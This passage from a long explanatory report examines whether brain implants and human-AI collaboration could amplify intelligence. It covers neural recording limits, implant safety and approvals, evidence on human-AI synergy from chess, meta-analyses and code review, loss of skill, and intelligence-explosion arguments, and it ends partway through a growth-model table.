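Other researchers still report reorganisation. *Cortical Plasticity After Surgical Tendon Transfer in Tetraplegics* describes paralysed patients in whom surgeons rerouted an elbow-bending muscle to close the hand. As the patients learned the new grip over several months, the muscle's representation in the cortex moved from the elbow area towards the hand area. The study was very small and calls the finding only an indication. *Beyond motor recovery*, a review of facial paralysis, reports long-lasting changes in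 the motor cortex, and says their extent correlates with how badly the face muscles move together when they shouldn't.

These findings are evidence that adult brain maps can change, but they don't contradict Makin and Krakauer, who don't claim that the maps are fixed. The elbow muscle's new position could reflect stronger use of existing connections, and maps alone can't rule this out. In both cases, the cortex involved was still controlling muscles. Evidence against their view would have to show tissue doing a different kind of work, and an implant that made people much cleverer might depend on such a change.

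Their view doesn't rule out large gains from training. Humans didn't evolve to read, but most people learn to, using existing visual and language areas of the brain. An interface might likewise support a new skill as valuable as reading, but people would have to build it from existing abilities, probably over years.

### Testing for better reasoning

None of the experiments on extra limbs or wristbands measured reasoning. In IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A*, Anders Sandberg, who was then studying human enhancement at Oxford, guessed that raising IQ by even one point across a society might be worth about 1% of GDP. He also said that a brain implant, like a piano lesson, might make the piano easier to learn without giving anybody the ability to play it instantly.

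To detect such a gain, researchers would have to randomly assign healthy adults to a working device or a sham that felt the same, and give both groups equal practice. A third group should spend the same time using the best ordinary software. The tests would need several kinds of problem that nobody had practised, such as verbal puzzles, unfamiliar mathematics and finding the fault in a machine, because an improvement on one kind may reflect only a narrow skill. The researchers would repeat the tests months later, with new questions in each round because people do better the second time they take a test.

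Researchers would have to test participants with the device both on and off. A gain that remained with the device off would mean the person had changed. A gain that appeared only with the device on could still count as intelligence amplification in Engelbart's sense, unless the software did just as well without the person.

Smaller gains take larger trials to detect. A simple comparison of two groups needs almost 400 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point rise in IQ. For a 15-point rise, it needs about 17 in each, which is fewer than Kieliba and colleagues trained to use the Third Thumb.

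## What limits how many neurons can be reached and how many people can be implanted?

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, while the brain has about 100 billion neurons. Wiring, heat and tissue damage make it hard to add many more electrodes. At most a few hundred people have ever had an implanted BCI. Getting one requires surgery, and nobody has yet followed enough patients to know how often implants do serious harm.

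### Doubling every seven years

Stevenson and Kording (2011, *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*) found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years for five decades. They predicted recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years. Musacchio (2026, *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*) concludes that their prediction has largely come true. Researchers now routinely record hundreds or thousands of neurons in animals, often with Neuropixels, thin silicon probes with thousands of recording sites.

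Getting from 1,000 neurons to one million takes about ten doublings. At seven years per doubling, that would take about 70 years, or until roughly the end of the century. Reaching all 100 billion neurons in the brain would take about 27 doublings, or more than 180 years.

Other estimates give a shorter doubling time. xcorr's blog post *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) refitted the data with more weight on large recent recordings and got 4.5 years. A model in which the doubling time shortens over time fitted better still, giving 3.6 years in 2021 and predicting recordings of a million neurons by 2045. Stevenson then redid his own analysis and got 4.5 to 5.6 years, although his running tally, Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, still gives about seven.

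The number of neurons recorded is growing fastest with optical imaging, doubling in just under two years by xcorr's estimate. Researchers usually alter neurons genetically so that they glow when active, then watch them through a microscope. Imaging sacrifices some speed, clarity or depth to record more neurons, as Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021) point out in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*. Brain tissue scatters light, so imaging works best near the surface.

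Nearly all the largest recordings come from laboratory animals, where a probe doesn't have to last for years. In people, BrainGate's first participant had 96 electrodes in 2004, and Neuralink's first had 1,024 in 2024. That is a doubling about every six years in the number of electrodes, which is not the same as the number of neurons recorded.

Recording from more neurons also brings diminishing returns. Hahn and colleagues found that each doubling of the electrodes added only a fixed amount to the quality of decoding. If this continues, exponential growth in electrodes will improve decoding by only that amount every six or seven years. Electrodes in new areas of the brain could add more, because they would pick up different information. But many neurons have little to do with the task at hand. In one recording of about 30,000 neurons in mice, which Urai and colleagues describe, only about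 18% of those in the primary visual cortex responded to the striped patterns the mice were looking at.

### Neuralink's targets

Neuralink has promised much faster growth. In June 2025 it presented plans for 3,000 electrodes per implant in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and more than 25,000 in 2028, doubling about every eight months. In late November 2026, Expansión's *Neuralink obtiene el aval de la FDA y avanza hacia la comercialización* (2026) still gave the number of electrodes as 1,024, so the company will probably miss its 2026 target. Neuralink built a system with 3,072 electrodes for rats in 2019, so making the electrodes can't be the only difficulty.

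Neuralink is also behind its own forecast for surgeries. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the company had told investors to expect 11 in 2024, 27 in 2025 and 79 in 2026, a total of 117. It had implanted 12 people by September 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Expands Human Trials As 12 Patients Clock 15,000 Hours*, and a little over 30 by November 2026. That is still more people than BrainGate implanted in its first 17 years.

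### Wires, data and heat

Reaching more neurons generally requires more electrodes. Neuralink's threads carry 16 electrodes each, so a million electrodes would need 62,500 of these threads, and each one would cut its own path through brain tissue.

Engineers can put more electrodes on each thread, but then they have to get all the signals out. A Neuropixels probe has thousands of recording sites but can use only a few hundred at a time. For Utah arrays, *Distributed implantable microchips as wireless networks for neural sensing and stimulation* identifies the wiring through the skull and the surgery as main obstacles to scaling up. It discusses placing many tiny wireless chips around the brain instead.

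Wireless implants have to send their data through the skin. *An Event based Body Coupled Transdural Telemetry for Intracortical Brain Computer Interfaces* gives a typical calculation:

1,000 channels × 30,000 samples per second × 10 bits = 300 million bits per second

Neuralink's Bluetooth link carries about one million bits per second, so the implant has to summarise the signal before sending it. If it sent only a three-bit spike count for each electrode, 50 times a second, 1,000 electrodes would produce 150,000 bits per second. A million electrodes would produce 150 million bits per second, about what a home Wi-Fi network can carry.

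The harder problem is that the implant has to do the summarising inside the head, where all the power it uses turns into heat. According to *NeuroGator*, keeping the surrounding tissue from warming by more than 1 °C typically limits a wireless implant to about 7.7 milliwatts. *Comparative analysis of energy transfer mechanisms for neural implants* cites a guideline of 2 °C and a simulation in which a unit in the skull could safely use 75 milliwatts. The limit depends on the implant's size and position as well as the permitted warming.

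The more generous figure allows 75 microwatts for each of 1,000 electrodes, but only 0.075 for each of a million. Engineers would need to make the electronics a thousand times more efficient or spread them over a larger area. Better chips will reduce the power needed for digital processing. The amplifiers are harder to improve, because a spike at the electrode is only about a ten-thousandth of a volt, and an amplifier needs a minimum current to keep its noise below that.

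Other ways of recording have their own physical limits. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) compared several for the mouse brain. Brain tissue scatters light, which limits optical recording, and magnetic resonance is limited by how water molecules move and lose their magnetic signal. The paper did not rule out recording every neuron, and suggested new ways of delivering electrodes and placing light detectors inside the tissue. Urai and colleagues extrapolate that recording every neuron in a mouse brain may be between two decades and a century away.

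### Scars and slipping threads

The brain reacts to an electrode as a foreign object. Immune cells and other support cells form a scar around it, which can separate the electrode from the neurons it should record. Electrodes also deteriorate. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) describes a study of 980 electrodes removed from three people after about three to six years, which found damage to coatings, insulation, shafts and tips. Doctors can't see this damage on a scan while the implant is in place. The damage doesn't necessarily ruin the recording, since Hahn's arrays lost only a small share of their working electrodes over nearly three years.

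Scarring also makes implants harder to remove. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* (Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues, 2023) reports that one of the brain's membranes had grown over all the arrays that surgeons took out. In one woman, a piece of tissue about five millimetres across, including some of the cortex, came out with the array. She was back to her usual activities the next day. In another participant, the surgeon decided it was unsafe to look for the last of the wires and may have left a short length behind.

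Neuralink uses flexible threads, which move with the brain and should irritate it less than stiff needles. But the threads can slip out, as most of Noland Arbaugh's did within weeks of his surgery. Neuralink disclosed this in May 2024 and changed how it processed the signals, according to unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026). The new software relied more on the combined activity of groups of neurons, and Arbaugh's cursor control recovered.

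In the next operation, surgeons also took steps to reduce the brain's movement and left a smaller gap between the implant and the brain's surface. Neuralink said that summer that no threads had retracted in its second participant. Reuters reported that the company had known about retraction from animal tests. Arbaugh could control a cursor without most of the electrodes, but a device that needed a million neurons might tolerate less loss.

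### The safety record

Rubin and colleagues' study is the longest safety record of any implanted BCI trial. It covers 14 people between 2004 and 2021, with a combined 12,203 days (about 33 years) with an implant. The team recorded 68 problems related to the device or the surgery. About half were skin irritation or other skin changes, mostly around the socket where the wires leave the head.

Six of the 68 were serious. Two men with previous brain injuries had seizures four days after surgery. Another man had a blood clot in his lungs after doctors stopped his blood thinners for the operation. A fourth had severe, prolonged seizures more than 18 months after surgery, and doctors never found the cause. All four continued in the trial. Nobody died or became permanently more disabled because of the device, and no infection reached the brain.

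This is encouraging, but 14 people are too few to rule out a substantial risk. If the true chance of death or permanent disability were 19%, a group of 14 would have no cases about one time in 20. To show with the same confidence that the risk is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 people without a single case. Rubin and colleagues calculate that their study had less than a 1% chance of detecting a doubling in the normal rate of brain infections.

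Data from more patients are available for deep brain stimulation, an established treatment in which surgeons place electrodes far inside the brain. Among 1,714 people who had it for a common kind of tremor, 3.4% had an infection, 2.4% had bleeding and 2.3% had seizures. The rates may be lower for electrodes that stay near the surface, but these figures are a better guide to the risks than the absence of cases among 14 people.

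There is even less evidence for other designs. Synchron's Stentrode reaches the brain through a vein, which avoids opening the skull. In its first trial, scans of four people showed no blocked vessels after a year. But the participants took anti-clotting drugs throughout, and in sheep, tissue has grown over the device and changed the shape of the vein.

A woman in Utrecht used electrodes on the surface of her brain at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those, they were her only way to start a conversation. Control then became unreliable, although nobody found a technical fault, and she stopped using the implant. Xing and colleagues argue that losing an ability somebody depends on can itself be a safety problem. They conclude that the evidence can't yet show which design is safest, or that any design is generally safe.

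The number of people with implants is uncertain. Xing and colleagues cite a review that counted 67 in long-term trials up to 2023, and another with broader criteria that counted 214. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* found 80. Many papers describe the same few people, so the size of the literature overstates the field's experience.

### Trials and approvals

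One implanted BCI, a Chinese device called NEO that controls a robotic glove, has market approval. Conventus Law's *China Clears World's First Invasive Brain-Computer Interface For Commercial Use* describes the approval as widely reported to be a world first. The Next Web (2026) reports that NEO has only eight sensors and that the operation takes about 90 minutes. According to *In a First, China Approves Brain Implant for Commercial Use* (Isaacs-Thomas, 2026), it is for people aged 18 to 60 with a neck injury who can still move their upper arms. The approval is therefore a poor guide to when anyone will be able to buy an implant with thousands of electrodes in the cortex.

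The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved a permanent BCI for controlling a computer. US doctors can prescribe an implant that detects the start of an epileptic seizure and stimulates the brain to stop it, but it doesn't let the user control anything. The FDA has cleared Precision Neuroscience's film of 1,024 electrodes, which sits on the surface of the brain, for up to 30 days' use.

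| Implant | Electrodes | People | Status in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NEO (Neuracle) | 8, outside the brain's covering | 32 in the main trial | On sale in China |
| N1 (Neuralink) | 1,024, in the cortex | More than 30 | FDA permission for a pivotal trial |
| Connexus (Paradromics) | More than 400, in the cortex | First long-term implant in June 2026 | Early trial |
| Stentrode (Synchron) | 16, in a vein | 4 in the first trial | Not approved for sale |
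| BrainGate | 96 or 192, in the cortex | 14 by the end of 2021 | Research only |

On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the FDA would let it begin LINK, a trial for people with severe paralysis from ALS. Dent (2026), in *Neuralink Receives FDA Approval For 'Pivotal' Brain Implant Trial In ALS Patients*, describes LINK as a "pivotal" trial, meaning one designed to provide the main evidence for an application to sell the device. According to unwire.hk, each participant is expected to take part for about 24 months, and the FDA may then need 12 to 18 months to review an application. If the company has to wait for full results from people who join in 2027, it is unlikely to start selling the implant before 2030. Neuralink hasn't said how many people it will enrol.

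Approval wouldn't be enough for wide use, because insurers and health services would also have to agree to pay. *Toward the Clinical Translation* found that only 17.9% of studies measured clinical outcomes. Most measured how well the decoder worked or people performed a task. *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust*, which draws lessons from deep brain stimulation, calls for trials that compare implants with the best existing aids, such as eye trackers, and count repeat operations and the burden on carers.

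### The risk to a healthy person

Someone with ALS may reasonably accept a risk of bleeding or infection to be able to talk to their family. A healthy person can already speak and type faster than any implant allows, so they would gain little or nothing by taking the same risk. A regulator could therefore approve a device for people with ALS but not for healthy people.

A healthy person also has more to lose. BrainGate's arrays go into the motor cortex, and its participants accepted the risk that their paralysis might get worse. Rubin and colleagues saw no sign of this, but they note that the participants were already so weak that a subtle loss of movement could have gone unnoticed. The same loss might end a pianist's career. We can't tell from the trials so far how likely it is, because no participant had normal use of their hands.

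Surgery might be safer in some ways for healthy people, who don't have the breathing problems of late-stage ALS or the clotting risks that often come with paralysis. But trials already exclude many of the patients at highest risk. Neuralink's speech trial excludes people with poorly controlled epilepsy or diabetes, a condition that requires MRI scans, or a moderate or high risk of serious complications from surgery, according to its listing on ClinicalTrialsFinder.

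A healthy user would also probably want upgrades. Someone who got a first implant at 25 and replaced it every ten years would have had five operations by 65. If each operation carried the 2.4% risk of bleeding seen in deep brain stimulation, the chance of at least one bleed would be about 11%. Not every bleed causes lasting harm, and better surgical robots may reduce the rate. But even at a tenth of that rate, a million first operations would cause about 2,400 bleeds.

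### Reaching neurons without electrodes in the brain

Several companies hope to avoid most of these problems by reaching neurons in other ways. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, plans to replace electrodes with molecules and carry the information by ultrasound, which goes deeper into tissue than light. In principle, gene therapy could make neurons produce a protein that reflects sound differently when the neurons are active, and a device outside the brain could detect the change. The company expects the work to take decades.

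Researchers have demonstrated parts of this. They have used ultrasound to predict the direction of monkeys' upcoming movements from blood flow in their brains, and to record brain activity in a man who had an artificial window in his skull. But blood flow lags neural activity by a second or more and reflects the combined activity of many neurons. Bone also distorts ultrasound, which is why the window helped. Reading individual neurons through an intact human skull would be a much bigger step. The gene therapy would have its own risks, and reversing it would be much harder than removing a headset.

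Subsense, a start-up in California, proposes to deliver nanoparticles to the brain through the nose and communicate with them using a headset. Other researchers have injected magnetic nanoparticles into the brains of mice and used them to stimulate neurons, which changed how the animals moved. That supports the stimulation half of the plan. Reading a person's intentions this way would also require the particles to reach the right neurons in large enough numbers, produce a signal the headset could detect, and stay harmless for years.

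Science Corporation is growing neurons in a device that sits on the brain's surface. The transplanted neurons extend fibres into the brain and form synapses there, so the electronics only have to communicate with cells inside the device. Each neuron can make thousands of synapses, so the transplanted neurons could reach far more of the brain than the same number of electrodes. In the company's experiments, mice could detect when light activated the transplanted cells. A human version would have to keep the cells alive and prevent the immune system from rejecting them. Surgeons would also have little control over which neurons the new fibres connected to, so the software and the user would have to learn what each connection did.

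## Do people working with computers outperform either one alone?

People who work with an AI system usually do better than people who work alone, which researchers call augmentation. Synergy is harder to achieve, because the pair has to beat both the person alone and the AI alone. On average, the pairs that researchers have tested do worse than the better of the two working alone.

A weak chess player who copies a strong program's moves plays far better than before, but no better than the program would alone, so this is augmentation without synergy. The argument for superintelligence depends on synergy. People can look for synergy without using an implant, and chess players began doing so in the 1990s.

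### Centaur chess

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls wondering what would happen if humans and machines played as partners instead. In 1998, he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where each could consult a computer. A month earlier, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. The machines caught both players' tactical mistakes, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

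Freestyle chess went further and allowed teams of any size to use any computers they liked. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament with three ordinary computers and four chess programs. In the final they beat a Russian grandmaster and his colleague, who also had computers, and they finished ahead of the chess supercomputer Hydra. Some grandmasters in the tournament were rated about 1,000 points higher than the two amateurs. Without computers, a player rated that far below an opponent would score about one point in 300 games.

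Kasparov concluded that a "weak human + machine + better process" could beat a strong computer, or a strong human who used a machine less well (quoted in Laboratorium, *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition*, 2010). *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) supports him on which skills matter. It compared the same people's results in ordinary chess, in centaur chess (a human playing with an engine, or chess program) and in events where engines play alone after humans have chosen and tuned them. Being good at ordinary chess didn't make people better at working with engines, and may have made them worse.

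One tournament is weak evidence that teams were generally better than computers. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a 2013 analysis, used a newer program to judge the moves in eight freestyle tournaments held between 2005 and 2008 and in games that computers played alone in the same years. Freestyle teams gave 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with the newer program's choices, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the computers'. Even in its best years, the human contribution was therefore small enough that whether teams or computers did better depended on the measure.

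Chow wrote in a 2010 mailing-list post, *AI in Chess/Kasparov*, that the amount a human could contribute to a human–computer chess team "keeps shrinking". In a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine playing alone came first and the best human–computer team came third. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the human's main job had been to decide which program to follow when several disagreed, but another program now makes that choice.

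People had the best chance of contributing in correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days to think about a move. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how he used to win. In one game he followed a line from a 2014 book. Engines of the time favored the book's next move because it kept an extra pawn, although the resulting endgame was a draw. Edwards found a different move that led to a winning endgame, too far ahead for the engines to calculate. Such chances became rare once engines based on neural networks arrived. He won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error.

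The next world final lasted from November 2022 to August 2025. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records that 126 of the 136 games were draws. The other ten were wins against a player who had died, and ten people shared the title.

Chess shows that a person's contribution can disappear within about 20 years of a machine overtaking the best human, but all those draws don't prove that people would add nothing in other fields. Chess is probably a draw when both sides play perfectly, so nobody can improve on engines that come close to perfection, whereas medicine and physics have no such limit in sight.

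The speed of communication between player and computer does not explain this result. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so choosing one conveys about five bits, and a correspondence player has days to send them.

### What the experiments find on average

For other tasks, the best evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together, drawn from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23.

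The result depended heavily on which partner was better alone. When the person was better than the AI, the pair beat the person by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding the person made the result worse by 0.54. Pairs also did worse than the better partner when choosing between fixed options (−0.27). They seemed to do better when creating something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), but this gain was small enough to be due to chance.

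Few of those experiments used generative AI, the kind behind today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with experiments that did, and found nearly the same pattern. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, pairs beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 70th percentile. Only 171 of the comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those the pairs did worse than the better partner working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Excluding the most unusual experiments reduced that gap to 0.20.

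These are averages over very different tasks, and some pairs beat both partners. The benefit to people may also be smaller than it looks, because gains were larger in small experiments. All the papers were peer reviewed, which takes months or years, so newer models now outperform many of those tested. A better model should help people more, but it also makes synergy harder, because the pair has to beat a stronger machine.

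### Knowing when to trust the machine

When a person makes the final decision, the pair's success depends on whether the person knows when to trust the AI. One team, whose results are in the 2024 meta-analysis, gave people the same kind of AI advice on several tasks. Two of them turned out very differently:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
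| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, exactly one of them would be right on about 48% of the hotel reviews. To score 69% overall, people would have had to side with the right one in about six of every ten such cases. They would have done better by always siding with the AI, which was right in nearly seven of every ten. By the same calculation, people sided with the right one in almost nine of every ten such cases on the birds. Always siding with the right one would have given 88% accuracy on the reviews and 95% on the birds.

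Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. But even experts can find this hard. Researchers paired a program that imitates human chess players with a much stronger engine and found many positions where a team could gain by letting the right partner choose the move. A chess expert could identify only a small share of these positions, and a network trained by trial and error, with no chess expertise, did better.

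Doctors had similar trouble in a trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2024. Fifty doctors diagnosed written cases, and half of the doctors had access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Newer models are better than GPT-4, so the gap on written cases may be wider now. In these cases, though, somebody had already examined the patients and written down the relevant facts, which is a large part of a doctor's job.

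The evidence from forecasting is more encouraging. In a study of 991 people by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, those who made predictions with help from GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have also overtaken, were about a quarter more accurate than those who used an older model that gave no forecasts. A version the researchers had told to be overconfident also helped, so part of the benefit may have come from discussing the question rather than from the advice.

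A faster neural link would not solve the problem of knowing when to trust the AI. Its verdict on a hotel review is a single bit, which anyone can read at a glance, but it is hard to tell whether the verdict is right. An implant might help if it could detect how sure the person felt, because software could then decide whose answer to use. But people can also report how sure they are by pressing a key.

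### The cost of checking

Checking takes time even for someone who knows what to look for. Software developers usually submit their work as pull requests, sets of changes that a colleague reviews before they go into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

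By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues estimate that using AI raised a developer's output by about 46%. The pull requests also got larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

Human reviewers couldn't keep up as the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which suggests that quality didn't collapse, but this measure can miss hidden bugs and code that is hard to maintain.

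The company was an unusually favourable case, with no limits on how much AI its developers could use. The study also counted pull requests rather than measuring their value. It had no condition in which AI worked alone, so it can't show whether developers working with AI outperform AI alone. The newest model it covered, Claude Opus 4.6, came out in February 2026, and newer models now outperform it.

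Reviewing AI-written code may also take more work per change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds when an AI had written the code. In a 2025 trial that He and colleagues mention, AI tools made experienced open-source developers 19% slower, although the developers thought they had been faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

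Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. Asking an AI to do it takes two minutes, and checking the answer takes 20. Three times in ten the answer is useless and the person has to do the task by hand anyway. The average is then 2 + 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 40 minutes, which saves a third of the time. If checking takes 45 minutes, the average rises to 65 minutes, which is longer than doing the task by hand. An implant that sent the request instantly would save two minutes in either case.

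Checking the answer automatically would save far more, and the company's automated reviews were a step toward that. But the person contributes less as the software does more of the checking.

Practice also seems to help, as Engelbart would have expected. In He and colleagues' study, developers' output was about 1.5 times its earlier level after three months of using AI and almost 2 times after nine months. But the AI models also improved during those months, and the study couldn't separate the two effects.

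### What the person still adds

In most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer, and the person then chose between them. A pair can also divide the work, as when the user of a robotic arm picks the cup and an AI copilot handles the grip. In the 2026 meta-analysis, pairs that divided the work did better than other pairs, relative both to people alone and to the better partner alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these pairs may also have differed in other ways.

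Medical researchers have used this approach to find relevant studies among large numbers of articles. In *A human-LLM collaborative annotation approach for screening articles*, a language model labelled articles about cancer trials and people checked some of its labels. People had to label about 80% fewer articles as a result. The method scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines what share of the relevant articles it finds with what share of its selections are relevant. The human checks also added something the language model lacked, since a second program trained on the jointly produced labels did better than one trained on the language model's labels alone.

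The 2026 meta-analysis was itself produced by people working with current AI models. Vaccaro and her co-authors chose the question, wrote the rules for including studies and planned the statistics. AI agents, some of them running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then screened 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and they describe these checks as small. This is close to the division of labour that Licklider wanted, but nobody has compared the outcome with a review done entirely by people or entirely by machines.

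Rules for choosing studies fill a few pages, which take minutes to dictate and much longer to think through, so a faster link between brain and computer would have saved the researchers little time.

A person may also know things the machine can't access. A doctor can see that a patient is hiding something, and a programmer may remember why a colleague wrote a strange piece of code ten years ago. This may be one reason AI raised output by about 44% in the company's newer code but only 12% in its older code, where the gain could be due to chance. The newer code also used more modern technology, and that could equally explain the difference.

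A faster link has the best chance of helping here, since the obstacle is getting what the person knows into the machine. But people can already do much of this without an implant, for instance by giving the AI the patient's records or ten years of the programmers' messages. An implant would have an advantage only for knowledge that people can't easily write down or say. Even then, it may not help if the programmer doesn't remember the reason for the strange code until the AI tries to delete it.

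### Loss of skill

A person working with a computer can get worse over time if the person stops practising. In a study published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without one. In a later exam without the chatbot, they did 17% worse than students who had practised without it. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm.

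These students were still learning, and an expert may forget more slowly. But He and colleagues cite research suggesting that long reliance on AI can also erode programmers' ability to evaluate and debug code, which they need in order to check the AI's work.

Computers can also make people better at working alone. Kasparov points out that chess programs gave children a top-level opponent at home, even in countries with few coaches. These children practised with the machine and then had to play without it. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster at 15 in 1958, setting an age record that stood until 1991. By 2010, the record had been broken another twenty times.

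A neural link wouldn't prevent the loss of skill, and it might speed it up. If getting an answer took no effort, people would have less reason to try a problem themselves first. Someone with a permanent implant might never need to do long division again, so forgetting how would matter little. It would be much worse to forget how to recognise a wrong answer, because they could no longer correct the machine.

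## Could amplified people build better amplifiers until they became superintelligent?

People can use one amplifier to help build the next, and Engelbart planned his laboratory around doing so. This could lead to superintelligence only if the gains didn't shrink too quickly from one round to the next. Nobody has the measurements to tell whether gains from implants would shrink that quickly. As long as a brain does part of the work at its usual speed, that part limits how much faster the whole process can go.

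### Bootstrapping

Engelbart (1962) recommended augmenting computer programmers first. A program has an unambiguous form that a computer can handle, and it is easy to check whether it works. His own researchers would also be writing many programs, so anything that made programmers more effective would speed up the research that had produced it. He called this the "basic regenerative feature" of his plan and later named the strategy bootstrapping.

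He wanted a group of four to six people to build tools for whatever programming their research required, and to use each tool immediately to build the next. The tools could be rough, since ideas that seemed essential at the start might later look obsolete. If the gains weren't obvious after a year or so, the group should turn to more careful science. Later, one team would keep improving the researchers' own tools while another turned the results into systems for everyone else.

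The Doug Engelbart Institute's *An ABC Model for Bootstrapping Collective IQ* describes Engelbart's later version of the idea, which separates an organisation's main work (A) from its efforts to improve that work (B). In bootstrapping, the results of B also improve B itself. If a mousetrap company buys a better press, by contrast, it can make more mousetraps, but the press doesn't help anyone choose the next press.

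The Doug Engelbart Institute says his laboratory produced more breakthroughs than perhaps any other before or since, but the institute exists to promote his ideas, and nobody ran a similar laboratory without bootstrapping to compare it with. Even if bootstrapping works, progress needn't speed up. A blacksmith can use a hammer to forge a better one, but the tenth hammer will hardly be better than the ninth.

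### From better tools to an explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that gains in intelligence would grow if machines designed their successors. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

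Good saw a smaller role for people. He thought that until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, the best intellectual work might come from people and machines in very close partnership, with the machine supplying speed and accuracy and the person supplying imagination. But he added that much of what takes imagination in an amateur chess player is routine for a master, and that programmers could make much of it routine for a machine. Computers later took over the human's role in human–computer chess teams in roughly this way.

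*SRG 4*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, includes a version of Good's argument with a person in place of the machine. An "ultraintelligent person" would be better than anyone else at improving people, and could therefore produce people who were better still. One commenter replied that a person much cleverer than everyone else might still not be clever enough to do this, just as a wasp far cleverer than every other wasp might still be unable to build a simple computer.

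The most important assumption here is what the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more capable than the one before, the 49th will be over 100 times as capable as the starting point. Chalmers also considered how the thesis might fail, with a 10% gain leading to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Even an infinite number of these generations would add up to an improvement of only about 21%, which would be remarkable for an implant but would not make people superintelligent.

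Chalmers finds the thesis fairly plausible. He points out that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing helped invent the computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. This suggests that small differences between designers can matter a lot. But an impressive invention isn't enough to support the thesis, which requires the invention to be a better inventor.

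His argument requires one ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise along with it. These don't have to form a single quantity called intelligence. For implants, the self-reinforcing ability would have to be building better implants, which takes surgeons, chemists and chip designers as well as programmers. No experiment has tested whether an implant makes anyone better at this. The closest example so far may be Casey Harrell's use of his speech implant to help write about what such implants need, though the implant restored his ability to contribute and didn't enhance it.

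### A simple growth model

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treats an intelligence explosion as a question about growth rates, in which a mind reinvests its intelligence in producing more. A simple equation for this is:

dI/dt = k · I^p

I is the ability of the person and computer together, starting at 1, and dI/dt is how fast it rises. The constant k sets the initial pace. The exponent p describes how much current ability affects further progress. If p is 0, ability has no effect. If p is 1, a pair that is twice as able improves twice as fast.

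Suppose that ability initially rises at a rate of 10% a year, so that k is 0.1:

| p | Ability after 1 year | After 10 years | Time to reach 100 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.103 | 2.3 | 180 years |
| 1 | 1.105 | 2.7 | 46 years |
| 1.5 | 1.108 | 4.0 | 18 years |

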